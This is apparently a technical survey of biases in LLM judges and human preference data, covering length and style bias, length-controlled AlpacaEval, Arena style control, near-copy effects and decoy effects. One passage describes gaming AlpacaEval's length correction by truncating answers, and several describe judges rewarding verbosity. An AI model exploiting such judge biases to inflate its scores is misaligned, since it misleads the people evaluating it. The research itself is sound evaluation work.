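With the mildest prompt, Claude and GPT-5.5 chose the better answer in these pairs every time, so the stricter prompts had no bias to remove and only did harm. Stricter prompts did help on pairs with almost no difference in quality, where they reduced how often GPT-5.5 chose the slightly worse answer with citations from 50.5% under the mildest prompt to zero.

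The usual safety checks would have missed the problem, because judges were still at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong and correctly declared ties when two answers had the same content. The loss appeared only when the answers differed moderately. A deterministic judge with a b of 2 has the same weakness after swap-averaging. It handles equal pairs and wide gaps correctly, but everything in between becomes a tie.

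Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost distinctions by splitting the task in two. A first call to the model rewrites each answer as a standard record without citations, listing the answer's conclusion, the completeness of its evidence and any missing support. A second call compares the records. The five judges tested this way chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases, at 5.3 to 5.9 times the price of a single call. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the first call may do part of the judging, because it notes what is missing.

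## Length preference in judges and leaderboards

Swapping the order of two answers does not change their lengths. A judge that prefers long answers can therefore pick the same winner in both orders and pass the swap test, and averaging the results from the two orders does not remove its length preference.

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers that one small chatbot wrote to three creative-writing prompts. GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer when the difference in word count was large enough. The longer answers may have been better, so the researchers also compared GPT-4's choices with human ones on a public dataset. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer response, but agreement was low where people had chosen the shorter one.

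### A bonus that fits the model perfectly

Suppose judges add 0.7 to the log-odds for every 100 words in a response, and the best of three responses is also the shortest:

| Response | Length | True reward | Length bonus | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| B | 200 words | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| C | 300 words | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

On their true rewards, A would beat B 62% of the time and C 73% of the time. With the bonus, B beats A 55% of the time, C beats B 55% and C beats A 60%. This reverses the ranking, but the cycle test detects no inconsistency because the log-odds still add up, with 0.2 for B over A and 0.2 for C over B making 0.4 for C over A.

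The Bradley–Terry model would still fit perfectly even if the bonus didn't grow linearly with length. Judges could add less for the third hundred words than for the second, and each response would still have a single bonus.

### Length effects that don't fit

The Bradley–Terry model fails when the effect of length levels off as the *difference* in length grows. Suppose three equally good responses have 100, 200 and 300 words, and the longer response in each pair gains an advantage of tanh(d/100), where d is the difference in words and tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens out at 1. A 100-word lead then gives an advantage of 0.76, and a 200-word lead gives 0.96. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 200-word advantage would have to equal the sum of the two 100-word advantages, which is 1.52. No set of scores therefore matches all three pairs.

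The Bradley–Terry model can also fail when there is a pairing effect, meaning that the effect of length depends on the rival answer. For example, a judge might reward extra detail when both answers make the same argument, but ignore it when one of them is plainly wrong.

Saito and colleagues found that the relation between length and GPT-4's verdicts had a different shape for each of their three prompts. A single correction for length is therefore unlikely to suit every prompt. This variation doesn't by itself break the Bradley–Terry model, since a reward model scores a response together with its prompt.

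### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark with 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's answer with a baseline model's answer, and the chatbot's score is its average win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily developers could game this score. The baseline model, also a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself by definition. When the researchers asked it for as much detail as possible, it scored 64.3%, and when they asked it to be concise, it scored 22.9%.

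They fitted a regression to the judge's preferences:

$$\text{log-odds of } m \text{ over } b = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

Here $m$ is the chatbot, $b$ is the baseline (not the position term), θ is general ability, $L$ is the length of an answer and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The corrected win rate is the average predicted probability over all instructions with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

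After the correction, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same prompts. The correction narrowed the range less for other chatbots. Between the concise and detailed prompts, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose from 9.4% to 23.2% before the correction and from 21.6% to 33.8% after it. Some of the remaining difference may be legitimate, since a request for detail can add content. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a chatbot's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

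Dubois and colleagues also reported that the correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. I give this limited weight as evidence that the corrected scores measure quality, because Arena voters also liked long answers.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied the same idea to human votes. LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added four features to the Bradley–Terry fit: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature $f$, the fit uses a normalised version of

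$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

so a difference of 20 tokens (word pieces) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The leaderboard then shows only the chatbots' own coefficients, which amounts to setting every difference in style to zero.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, while no formatting feature had one above 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, a response one unit longer than its rival gains about 43 points on the Elo scale. Controlling for style lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

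These regressions give each chatbot one score for all its answers, so they can estimate a length coefficient from whether the same chatbot wins more often with its longer answers. The coefficient measures pure bias only if those longer answers aren't better for other reasons. LMSYS notes that on a reasoning question, working through the steps can make an answer both longer and more accurate. The regression may then count the benefit of the reasoning as style and deduct it from the score of every chatbot that shows its work.

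Developers could exploit the same weakness in AlpacaEval. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The losses then coincided with short answers, so the regression attributed them to length. The win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, more than three times the original figure.

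The 2024 rankings are long out of date, but the method is still in use. The site, now called Arena, controls for style by adding features to its Bradley–Terry fit, according to its *FAQ*. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the features to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, also controls for length, formatting and loading time on its own leaderboard, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

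Arena uses different corrections in different settings. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the search leaderboard went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model by default, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from comparisons shown in the middle of an ordinary chat. It found that these votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier turns, and it added a term for each bias.

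### Why comparisons can't separate quality from length

A leaderboard scores chatbots, but often the aim is to score individual responses. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that adding a length term can't work in that case without further information. In their model, each response has a quality θ and a presentation feature $x$, such as its length:

$$\text{log-odds of first over second} = (\theta_1 - \theta_2) + c\,(x_1 - x_2) + b$$

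The coefficient $c$ measures the judge's preference for the feature, and $b$ is the position term. Lowering $c$ by any amount δ and raising every response's θ by δ times its $x$ leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, because the two changes cancel in every comparison. The labels therefore determine $b$ and the sum θ + $cx$, but not how to split that sum between θ and $cx$.

The three responses above show what this means in practice. All three rows of this table predict exactly the same choices:

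| Assumed bonus per 100 words | Quality of A | Quality of B | Quality of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

C is the best response in the top row, equal to the other two in the middle row, and the worst in the bottom row.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. The refitted scores explained the verdicts equally well whatever value of $c$ they imposed, with log-likelihoods that matched to four decimal places. The same held with far more comparisons, up to 6,320 in the largest sets.

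Software still returns a single answer, because researchers usually add a penalty, or prior, that favours small values of θ and $c$. When the penalty on $c$ is weak, the estimate is approximately

$$\hat c \approx \frac{\text{Cov}(\theta + cx,\; x)}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

which is the slope of a line through the fitted rewards plotted against length. The correction therefore removes any linear relation between reward and length, on the assumption that true quality has none. In the example the slope is 0.2, so the "corrected" responses come out tied, although the real bonus is 0.7 and A is the best.

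The same problem affects reward models. A network that reads a response can work out its length, so it can cancel the effect of a separate length term on the reward. A developer who adds such a term during training and removes it afterwards can't rely on the preference labels to have set it correctly.

### Fifteen judges

To measure the bias, Xu and colleagues wrote answers whose quality they controlled. Each was an overview of the Moon made of six true or false statements. About half also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content, and the researchers assigned these almost independently of quality. Each set had 30 answers, five of them fully correct. Fifteen LLM judges compared the pairs in both orders, and the test was how many of the five correct answers ended up in the top five. These are some of the results:

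| Judge | Coefficient for elaboration | Correct answers found, plain fit | Correct answers found, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.78 | 50% | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 1.45 | 64% | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 56% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 93% | 87% |

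Five low-cost judges strongly favored elaboration, and correcting for this raised their scores by 20 to 32 points. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen are statistically significant, since the other three judged at most five sets each. Judging in both orders and taking a majority vote gave no improvement.

Xu and colleagues describe the bias as absent in frontier judges, which somewhat overstates their results. These judges saw only one to three sets each, and a perfect score shows only that any bias was too small to push a fully correct answer out of the top five. Their coefficients also aren't all close to zero. DeepSeek-V4-flash, which also scored 100%, had a coefficient of 0.63. Even that might not reflect real bias, because if the fitted quality scores have a standard deviation of 2, a chance correlation of 0.1 between quality and elaboration is enough to produce a coefficient of 0.4. I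 think frontier judges have much less of this bias than cheap ones, and possibly none.

Word count may also be the wrong thing to correct for. When two answers had the same content, GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate one every time, but it marked down answers with obvious padding. It seems to favor answers that appear substantial, which word count measures only roughly.

### Trusted labels and controlled rewriting

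Xu and colleagues propose two ways to get the missing information. One is to collect a few trusted labels, from people or a stronger judge, and to use the correction only if it doesn't reduce the scores' agreement with those labels.

The test was run on 60 sets of answers. Where length was a real sign of quality, ten or more trusted labels never switched on the correction by mistake, though with a sample of this size the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. The test often missed real bias. Where the correction would have helped, 40 labels switched it on only 59% of the time. Those labels cost about $0.14, ten times as much as the cheap judge's own comparisons, but one decision can cover many similar sets.

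The other way is to write the same content at two lengths and require both versions to have the same quality score. Quality then cancels when a judge compares them, leaving only the preference for length and the position term. Swapping the order separates these two. In the earlier example, a 300-word version of A with no new content would beat the original 80% of the time, or by 1.4 in log-odds. This gives the length bonus of 0.7 per 100 words, and subtracting it puts A back in first place.

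With this design, more data does help. The evidence about $c$, measured in log-likelihood, rose from 10.8 with eight pairs of versions to 172.7 with 40. But it is hard to lengthen a text without changing its quality. Xu and colleagues could add empty clauses to a list of facts, whereas a longer version of a real explanation may be clearer or more tedious.

### When length is a sign of quality

Removing the effect of length helps on some data but not all. LLMBar, a set of response pairs with human-checked answers, includes pairs designed so that the worse response looks more appealing. In one group of these pairs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer response 40% of the time, though the longer response was better in only 13% of pairs. Xu and colleagues used the correct answers to train a correction for length and formatting, and the judge's accuracy rose from 58% to 86%. In LLMBar's natural pairs,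 the judge preferred longer responses about as often as they were better, and the correction made almost no difference.

On SummEval, where longer summaries tend to have higher human ratings, correcting for length without trusted labels reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%. The correction also made results slightly worse on Nectar, a dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4. That result is weaker evidence that length reflects quality, because GPT-4 itself rewards detail. In simulations, the benefit of the correction shrank steadily as the correlation between quality and length rose, and became a loss at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

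People differ in how much they value length. Arena's voters favoured longer answers, and Scale AI reports a strong preference for them among its users. But *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant effect of length in 12,249 choices by researchers between answers to scientific questions. On the same pairs, the LLM judges Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B strongly preferred longer answers, so using either in place of the researchers would add a preference for length. Skywork-Critic-70B, which its developers trained specifically to judge responses, had almost no preference. The analysis also controlled for how much unique content each answer had, which may account for some of what people like about long answers. An explicit instruction meant to counter length bias changed at most 3% of each judge's verdicts.

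## Near-copies in Chatbot Arena and in three-answer menus

A response's score can include a preference for length, because length is a property of that response alone. Two versions of one chatbot may be near-copies of each other and have little in common with a third model, but no adjustment to their separate scores can express that, because similarity is a property of a pair.

### Two recordings of Beethoven

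*Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) recounts Debreu's 1960 objection to Luce, which used records as an example. A music lover who can have either Beethoven's Eighth Symphony or a Debussy quartet usually takes the Beethoven. If a second recording of the Eighth, by the same orchestra under another conductor, is also available, the Debussy becomes the most likely choice of the three, because the two Beethoven recordings split the choices that the first used to get alone.

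Suppose the Beethoven wins 60% of the time against the Debussy. Luce's axiom keeps the odds between them at three to two when another record is added. An equally good second recording of the Beethoven has the same odds against the Debussy, so the three records split the choices 3:3:2 and the Debussy falls to 25%. In Debreu's example, the Debussy keeps its 40% and each Beethoven gets 30%. Economists later retold the story with a commuter who can drive or take a blue bus, and who is then also offered a red bus that differs only in color.

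Replacing the logistic function with another curve doesn't help. McFadden shows this in *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) with two bicycles and a pony. People split evenly between any two of them, but when all three are offered, the pony gets half the choices and each bicycle gets a quarter. The psychologist Amos Tversky proved in 1972 that a model with one fixed value per option must rank the options consistently across menus, so three options that tie in every pair must each get a third of the choices when offered together.

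In Tversky's own account, elimination by aspects, a commuter thinks of a feature at random, drops the options that lack it, and repeats this until one is left. A commuter who thinks of convenience first drops both buses and drives. One who thinks of the environment first drops the car and ends up on one of the buses. Adding a red bus doesn't change how often commuters think of convenience first, so the car keeps its share.

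Economists reproduce the same pattern by assuming that tastes differ between people rather than from moment to moment. Committed drivers keep driving, and the bus passengers split between the buses. Choices pooled across people can look much the same under either explanation.

### Similar options are easier to tell apart

Most annotators see only two responses, so there is no third one to take votes from. In pairs, similarity instead makes preferences more lopsided. Rieskamp and colleagues describe an experiment with three gambles, each worth about 87 cents on average: a 29% chance of $3, a 5% chance of $17.50 and a 9% chance of $9.70.

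People preferred the $3 gamble to the $17.50 one 59% of the time, and the $17.50 gamble to the $9.70 one 72% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds add (0.36 + 0.94 ≈ 1.31), so the $3 gamble should beat the $9.70 one 79% of the time, but it won only 51% of the time. This is probably because the $17.50 and $9.70 gambles have similar-looking chances of winning, 5% and 9%, so people comparing them focus on the prizes, and $17.50 is nearly twice $9.70.

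### Votes between relatives

Language models come in families of near-copies, and Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for the same pattern in Chatbot Arena votes. They gave every pair of models a label from public names and documentation, before using any votes. Some pairs were versions of one model, such as the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4. Others were different sizes from one generation, such as Llama 3 8B and 70B, or came from one lab but different generations. The rest were unrelated. They then fitted

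$$\text{log-odds of A over B} = k\,(r_A - r_B)$$

where the multiplier $k$ is 1 for unrelated pairs and takes one value for each kind of relative. A $k$ of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and one of 70% into 76%.

This is Xing's equation without the default, and with three multipliers tied to labels fixed in advance instead of a separate multiplier for every pair. It has far less freedom to adjust to the votes, so it can fail to fit them.

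The main dataset has 1.8 million votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. Without ties and rarely compared pairs, 1.14 million votes remain. Votes between versions were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). The ratio was 1.26 for votes between sizes (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other votes within one lab (1.01 to 1.19).

For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes (those that weren't ties), while their results against the same other models imply 60.3%. The corresponding log-odds are 0.61 and 0.42. Their ratio, 1.45, is more extreme than that of the typical pair of sizes.

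The same comparison works for every pair with enough shared opponents, and it doesn't depend on fitting $k$. For unrelated models, the direct log-odds rise by 0.99 for each unit that the shared opponents imply, close to the 1 that the Bradley–Terry model requires. They rise by 1.28 for versions, 1.23 for sizes and 1.10 for other models from one lab. Xing's cycle test had detected that one score per model doesn't quite fit Arena votes, but it couldn't show which pairs were responsible. Pairs of related models seem to account for some of the mismatch.

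### Noise that cancels

One explanation is that a voter's impressions of two related answers go wrong in the same direction. Suppose the impression of each answer is its reward plus random noise, and the voter picks the answer that makes the better impression. Let the noise have standard deviation τ for every answer, and correlation ρ between the two. The difference between the impressions then has a mean of $r_A - r_B$ and a variance of

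$$\tau^2 + \tau^2 - 2\rho\tau^2 = 2\tau^2(1-\rho)$$

If the noise follows a normal distribution, A wins with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\tau\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

where Φ is an S-shaped curve very close to the logistic one. A higher ρ shrinks the denominator, so the same reward gap wins more often. A voter who dislikes a chatty tone, for example, marks down both versions of a chatty model, and the dislike cancels when the two meet. It doesn't cancel against a terse rival.

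Relative to unrelated pairs with correlation $\rho_0$, the multiplier is

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho}}$$

A $k$ of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 if unrelated models share no noise, and to a higher correlation if they share some.

Ratings can test this more directly than votes. Bakshi and colleagues used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen. After they subtracted each model's average rating, the ratings of two versions of one model correlated at 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. With these figures, the formula gives a multiplier of 1.31, close to the Arena estimate. But PRISM contains only two pairs of versions.

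When the multipliers differ between pairs, whatever the cause, the log-odds around a loop generally don't sum to zero, as in Xing's three-response example. No set of scores can then reproduce all the votes.

### Ties, launch dates and wording

The size of the effect depends on how the analysis treats ties:

| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped (main result) | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
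| Ties as a separate outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| New scores for every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| First four weeks of each model dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Prompt mix matched to unrelated pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of the same model, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Near-copies thus tend to tie often, but the remaining votes tend to favour one side. Counting a tie as half a win for each side pulls the win rate towards 50% and hides much of this one-sidedness.

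Launch timing explains little of the effect. Arena shows a new model very often in its first weeks, frequently against its predecessor, which could distort the multipliers, but they hardly change when each model gets a new score every week. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so launching together doesn't produce the effect.

A smaller release of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17 on 53 newer models. Together they differ clearly from 1, though none is well established on its own. MultiPref, a dataset of randomly paired models, gave 1.47 for sizes and 1.11 for models from one lab, but both intervals include 1. Within these limits, the effect on Arena looks real. How large it is for versions is much less certain, since the main estimate rests on 17 pairs from 12 families.

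Bakshi and colleagues also replaced the family labels with measures of how alike two models' answers were. In the 2025 votes, each standard deviation of similarity in wording raised the multiplier by 12%, and the family labels then added almost nothing. In the 2024 votes, similar formatting was the better predictor, and the labels still helped. In both years, similarity of meaning predicted less than similarity of wording or formatting. Shared ancestry itself makes answers read alike, so these associations don't prove that wording causes the effect.

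### What changes on a leaderboard

Correcting for related models changed ratings by 2.2 points on average and by at most 8, and no two sibling models swapped places. About 89% of the votes compare unrelated models. These votes largely determine the scores, so most of the error is in the predictions for matchups between related models.

Bakshi and colleagues found that, on held-out votes, the predicted log-odds between relatives were about 9% too close to even. This error is small. Where the scores predict a 60% win rate, the better prediction is 61%. The correction roughly halves the error, but most of its improvement in predicting votes comes from predicting ties.

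It is also unclear whether the correction helps with models that weren't used to estimate it. Multipliers estimated on older models overcorrected when applied to newer ones, and the gain in predicting which model wins was too small to establish.

A lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one can avoid the problem by comparing them directly. In simulations based on the fitted multipliers, about 260 decisive votes between the two versions were enough to measure the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. With votes against other models, an error of about 2.5 points remained however many votes the lab collected. These results depend on the multipliers being right, so they show how much error the effect would cause but aren't further evidence for it.

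### Adding a near-copy to the menu

Arena's data come from two-answer comparisons, which can't show whether a near-copy takes votes mainly from the answer it resembles. To test this, Bakshi and colleagues had eight inexpensive models answer 200 Arena prompts. Four LLM judges (DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) then chose the best of two or three answers, making 138,400 judgments in all.

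The key menus contain two siblings and an outsider. In the control menus, an unrelated model of about the same strength replaces one sibling. Luce's axiom requires the odds of the outsider over the remaining sibling to be the same in both kinds of menu. Matching the strength matters because judges also react to position. A judge that sometimes picks a slot regardless of content pulls every answer's share towards a third, and this would change the odds by different amounts in the two kinds of menu if the replacement were much stronger or weaker than the sibling it replaced.

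With choices pooled over all prompts, the near-copy raised the log-odds of the outsider over the remaining sibling by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). The shift was positive for all four judges, ranging from 0.07 to 0.14. The second bicycle raises the pony's log-odds over the first bicycle from 0 to 0.69, so the judges showed about a seventh of the full effect.

The nested logit, a standard model in economics, covers the range between no effect and the full one. It groups similar options into nests and gives each nest a number λ between 0 and 1. Two options in one nest have log-odds equal to their reward gap divided by λ, so $k = 1/\lambda$. With $n$ equally good options in a nest, the log-odds of each against an outsider fall by

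$$(1-\lambda)\ln n$$

At λ = 1 nothing changes, as Luce's axiom requires, and near λ = 0 the copies split one option's votes. A shift of 0.10 from one extra copy corresponds to a λ of about 0.86, and therefore to a $k$ of 1.17, which is within the range of the Arena multipliers.

This agreement is weaker than it appears. For three of the four judges, Luce's axiom predicted choices among three answers better than the λ values estimated from pairs did. Claude Haiku 5.5's choices gave a λ of 1.21 for siblings of different sizes, because adding the larger model took votes from the outsider instead of from its smaller sibling. Evidence from people is even more limited. In PRISM, the shift was clear only when the siblings were Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1.

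### Pooled prompts and single prompts

Bakshi and colleagues then compared the odds on one prompt at a time. The average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 each still showed a clear shift of 0.12, while the estimates for the other two judges were slightly negative and compatible with zero.

Pooling can create a similarity effect even if every choice obeys Luce's axiom. Suppose two siblings are equally good at code and equally bad at poetry, and an outsider is the reverse. Each sibling has odds of four to one against the outsider on code, and one to four on poetry. Half the prompts are of each kind:

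| Prompts | First sibling and outsider, two answers | First sibling and outsider, with the twin added |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 80% and 20% | 44% and 11% |
| Poetry | 20% and 80% | 17% and 67% |
| All | 50% and 50% | 31% and 39% |

The odds stay at four to one on code and one to four on poetry, but the pooled log-odds of the outsider over the first sibling rise from 0 to 0.24, more than twice the shift that the judges showed. This happens because the twin takes many of its sibling's votes on the subject where the two siblings are strong, but few of the outsider's votes on the subject where they are weak.

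Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. When one version of a model did unusually well on a prompt, the other version tended to do well too. Their win shares had a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. The Arena multipliers may have the same cause. Sorting the prompts into 20 topics didn't remove them, but a topic such as code still covers very different questions, and Arena rarely collects repeated votes on one prompt.

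A leaderboard gives a model one score for code and poetry together, so it can't match the bottom row of the table in both menus. A reward model scores each answer to a particular prompt, so it can give the siblings high rewards on code and low ones on poetry, and fit every choice in the example exactly. Only a similarity effect *within* a prompt would distort its rewards, and the judges' evidence is weakest for that effect.

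Near-copies could still be a problem, because developers often collect preferences between two samples from the same chatbot, and two such answers to one prompt can be very similar. If all the pairs in a dataset were like this, a larger $k$ would only stretch the rewards. But if the dataset also included pairs from different chatbots, no single scale would fit both kinds of pair. With a $k$ of 1.17, a true reward gap of 1 would look like 1.17 between samples from one chatbot and like 1 between chatbots.

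Bakshi and colleagues looked for this in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries from 2020. They estimated a $k$ of 1.17 (1.08 to 1.24) for two samples from the same model, relative to comparisons of a human-written summary with a model's. But the training data alone gave 1.02 and the validation data 1.08, and both intervals include 1. The combined estimate is higher than either, which may partly reflect differences between the two parts. Judgments also became less decisive as the summaries grew more alike, the opposite of the Arena pattern. The researchers call the result inconclusive, which seems right.

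### When equivalent answers mislead training

Near-copies could do more damage if annotators chose from longer menus. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For example, a chatbot might be guessing a person's favourite pet, where half of people love dogs and half love cats. Offered "dog" and "cat", people choose each word half the time. If the menu also contains "feline", a model that gives all three words equal rewards predicts that people will choose each a third of the time. But dog lovers have no reason to change their minds, so "dog" should keep its half, and "cat" and "feline" should get a quarter each.

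Training infers rewards from choices. Suppose 60% of annotators want one kind of answer and 40% want another, and every menu has two answers of the popular kind and one of the unpopular kind. Each popular answer gets 30% of the choices and the unpopular one gets 40%, as with the records in Debreu's example. Fitting the usual formula, extended to three answers, gives the unpopular answer a reward ln(4/3), or 0.29, higher than each popular one. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards what the minority wants. If every menu had one answer of each kind, the fit would put the popular answer ahead by 0.41.

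When annotators don't distinguish between answers of the same kind, the more popular kind earns the higher reward only if its share of the choices in mixed menus, those containing both kinds, exceeds its average share of the answers in them. In a mixed pair it is always half the answers, so any majority is enough. In larger menus, it needs more support the more often the chatbot writes it. If the chatbot writes the popular kind 80% of the time and annotators see four answers at once, that kind makes up 66% of the answers in mixed menus, so it doesn't earn the higher reward even if annotators choose it 60% of the time.

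To test this on a real network, Xu, Dong and colleagues trained reward models on answers to "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more fully. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who chose one of its own fuller answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the annotators' choice in about 70% of test pairs. A model trained on menus of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers did worse than guessing and usually scored the GPT-3.5 answer higher. In those menus, the three GPT-4 answers split their 70%, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer.

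This reversal happens only when the answers are almost interchangeable. Under the nested-logit formula, three copies reverse a 70% preference only if λ is below about 0.23. At a λ of 0.85, typical of the three-answer menus above, the reward gap in GPT-4's favour would shrink from 0.85 to 0.68 and the ranking would not change. Both results can be right, because repeated samples of a one-sentence fact are probably much closer to interchangeable than answers from two sibling models. But the experiment used a single prompt and simulated annotators, so it is weak evidence of how often such reversals would occur in ordinary data.

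Standard reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning fails in this way only with menus of three or more answers, and so does DPO. Two less common methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), can fail even with pairs, because they use the chatbot's probability of writing a response to measure that response's reward.

Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea to another. Inclusive learning then makes each wording of the preferred idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other. If the preferred idea has 10 possible wordings and the other has 100, the chatbot expresses the preferred idea only 15 times in 115, or 13% of the time. DPO avoids this by measuring each response's probability relative to its probability under the original chatbot. Xu, Dong and colleagues expect both methods to drift towards long answers because a long explanation has many more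 possible wordings than a short one, but they didn't test this on a real chatbot.

They suggest splitting a choice from a longer menu into several pairs, but warn that this may have its own flaws. Whether it works depends on what annotators report. If they mark only their favourite of the three answers, the unpopular answer beats each popular one in 40% of menus and loses to it in 30%, so the pairs reproduce the error. If they rank all three, 60% place both popular answers above the unpopular one, and the pairs give the correct order.

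## Decoys and compromise options when several responses are ranked

Adding a near-copy of an answer usually makes people choose that answer less often. In the attraction effect, however, adding a visibly worse copy, called a decoy, makes them choose the original more often.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) demonstrated the effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* with 153 business students, who chose between products described by two numbers. One choice was between a six-pack of beer at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 and another at $2.60 with a rating of 70. The decoy was a third six-pack at $1.80 with a rating of 40. It was plainly worse than the other $1.80 beer, but not plainly worse than the $2.60 one, because it cost less.

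Students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time. Yet adding a decoy raised the share of the target, the product that beat the decoy, by an average of about 9 percentage points across six kinds of product. For one car, the share rose from 44% to 66%, a shift of 0.9 in log-odds.

The decoy may work by widening the range of quality ratings, so that the 20-point gap between beers rated 50 and 70 looks smaller when the list also includes one rated 40. If so, a beer rated 30 should have helped the target more, but decoys of that kind had no larger effect. Decoys that matched the target's quality at a higher price, such as $2.20, raised its share by only 4 percentage points, compared with 13 for lower-quality decoys.

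Attraction is a bigger problem for choice models than the similarity effect. Adding a second recording of Beethoven changes the odds between the existing records, but none of them is chosen more often. Attraction also violates a weaker rule, called regularity, which says that adding an option can never raise another option's share. Luce's model and Tversky's elimination by aspects both obey regularity.

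The compromise effect, in which an option gains share by being in the middle, does not require an inferior option. In Simonson (1989), *Choice Based on Reasons*, 372 students chose between products such as televisions. A $299 television with a picture quality of 80 got 48% of the choices when it was priced between a $350 model and a $146 one, but only 23% when it was the cheapest. Middle options gained share even when one of the extremes was marked as unavailable, and one calculator battery rose from 40% to 66% under this condition.

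Simonson also estimated both effects in log-odds, the units of the reward gap. Beating a decoy added 1.17 to an option's log-odds of being chosen, and being the compromise added 0.63. The rough estimate of the order effect in human preference labels was 0.13.

Simonson's explanation is that people who can't decide look for a choice they can defend, and an option that clearly beats another is easy to defend. Students who expected the class to evaluate their choices showed a stronger attraction effect, by 0.44, but not a stronger compromise effect. Annotators who must write a reason for each verdict are in a somewhat similar position, so the requirement could make them more sensitive to decoys.

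### Does attraction need numbers?

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that the attraction effect mostly disappears when options don't come with numbers such as a price and a quality rating, which few chatbot answers have. They ran 19 studies in which people could taste, see or otherwise judge at least one attribute directly, and found no attraction effect in any of them. Adding a watered-down grape drink to a choice between cherry and grape cut the share of people choosing normal grape from 53% to 39%, although this drop was only marginally significant.

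They then held the options constant and changed only the presentation. For gambles, they gave the chance of winning either as a percentage or as a shaded part of a wheel. For televisions, they gave picture quality either as a rating or as a photograph:

| Choice | Target's share, numbers only | Target's share, with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble, first study | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gamble, second study | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
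| Television | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

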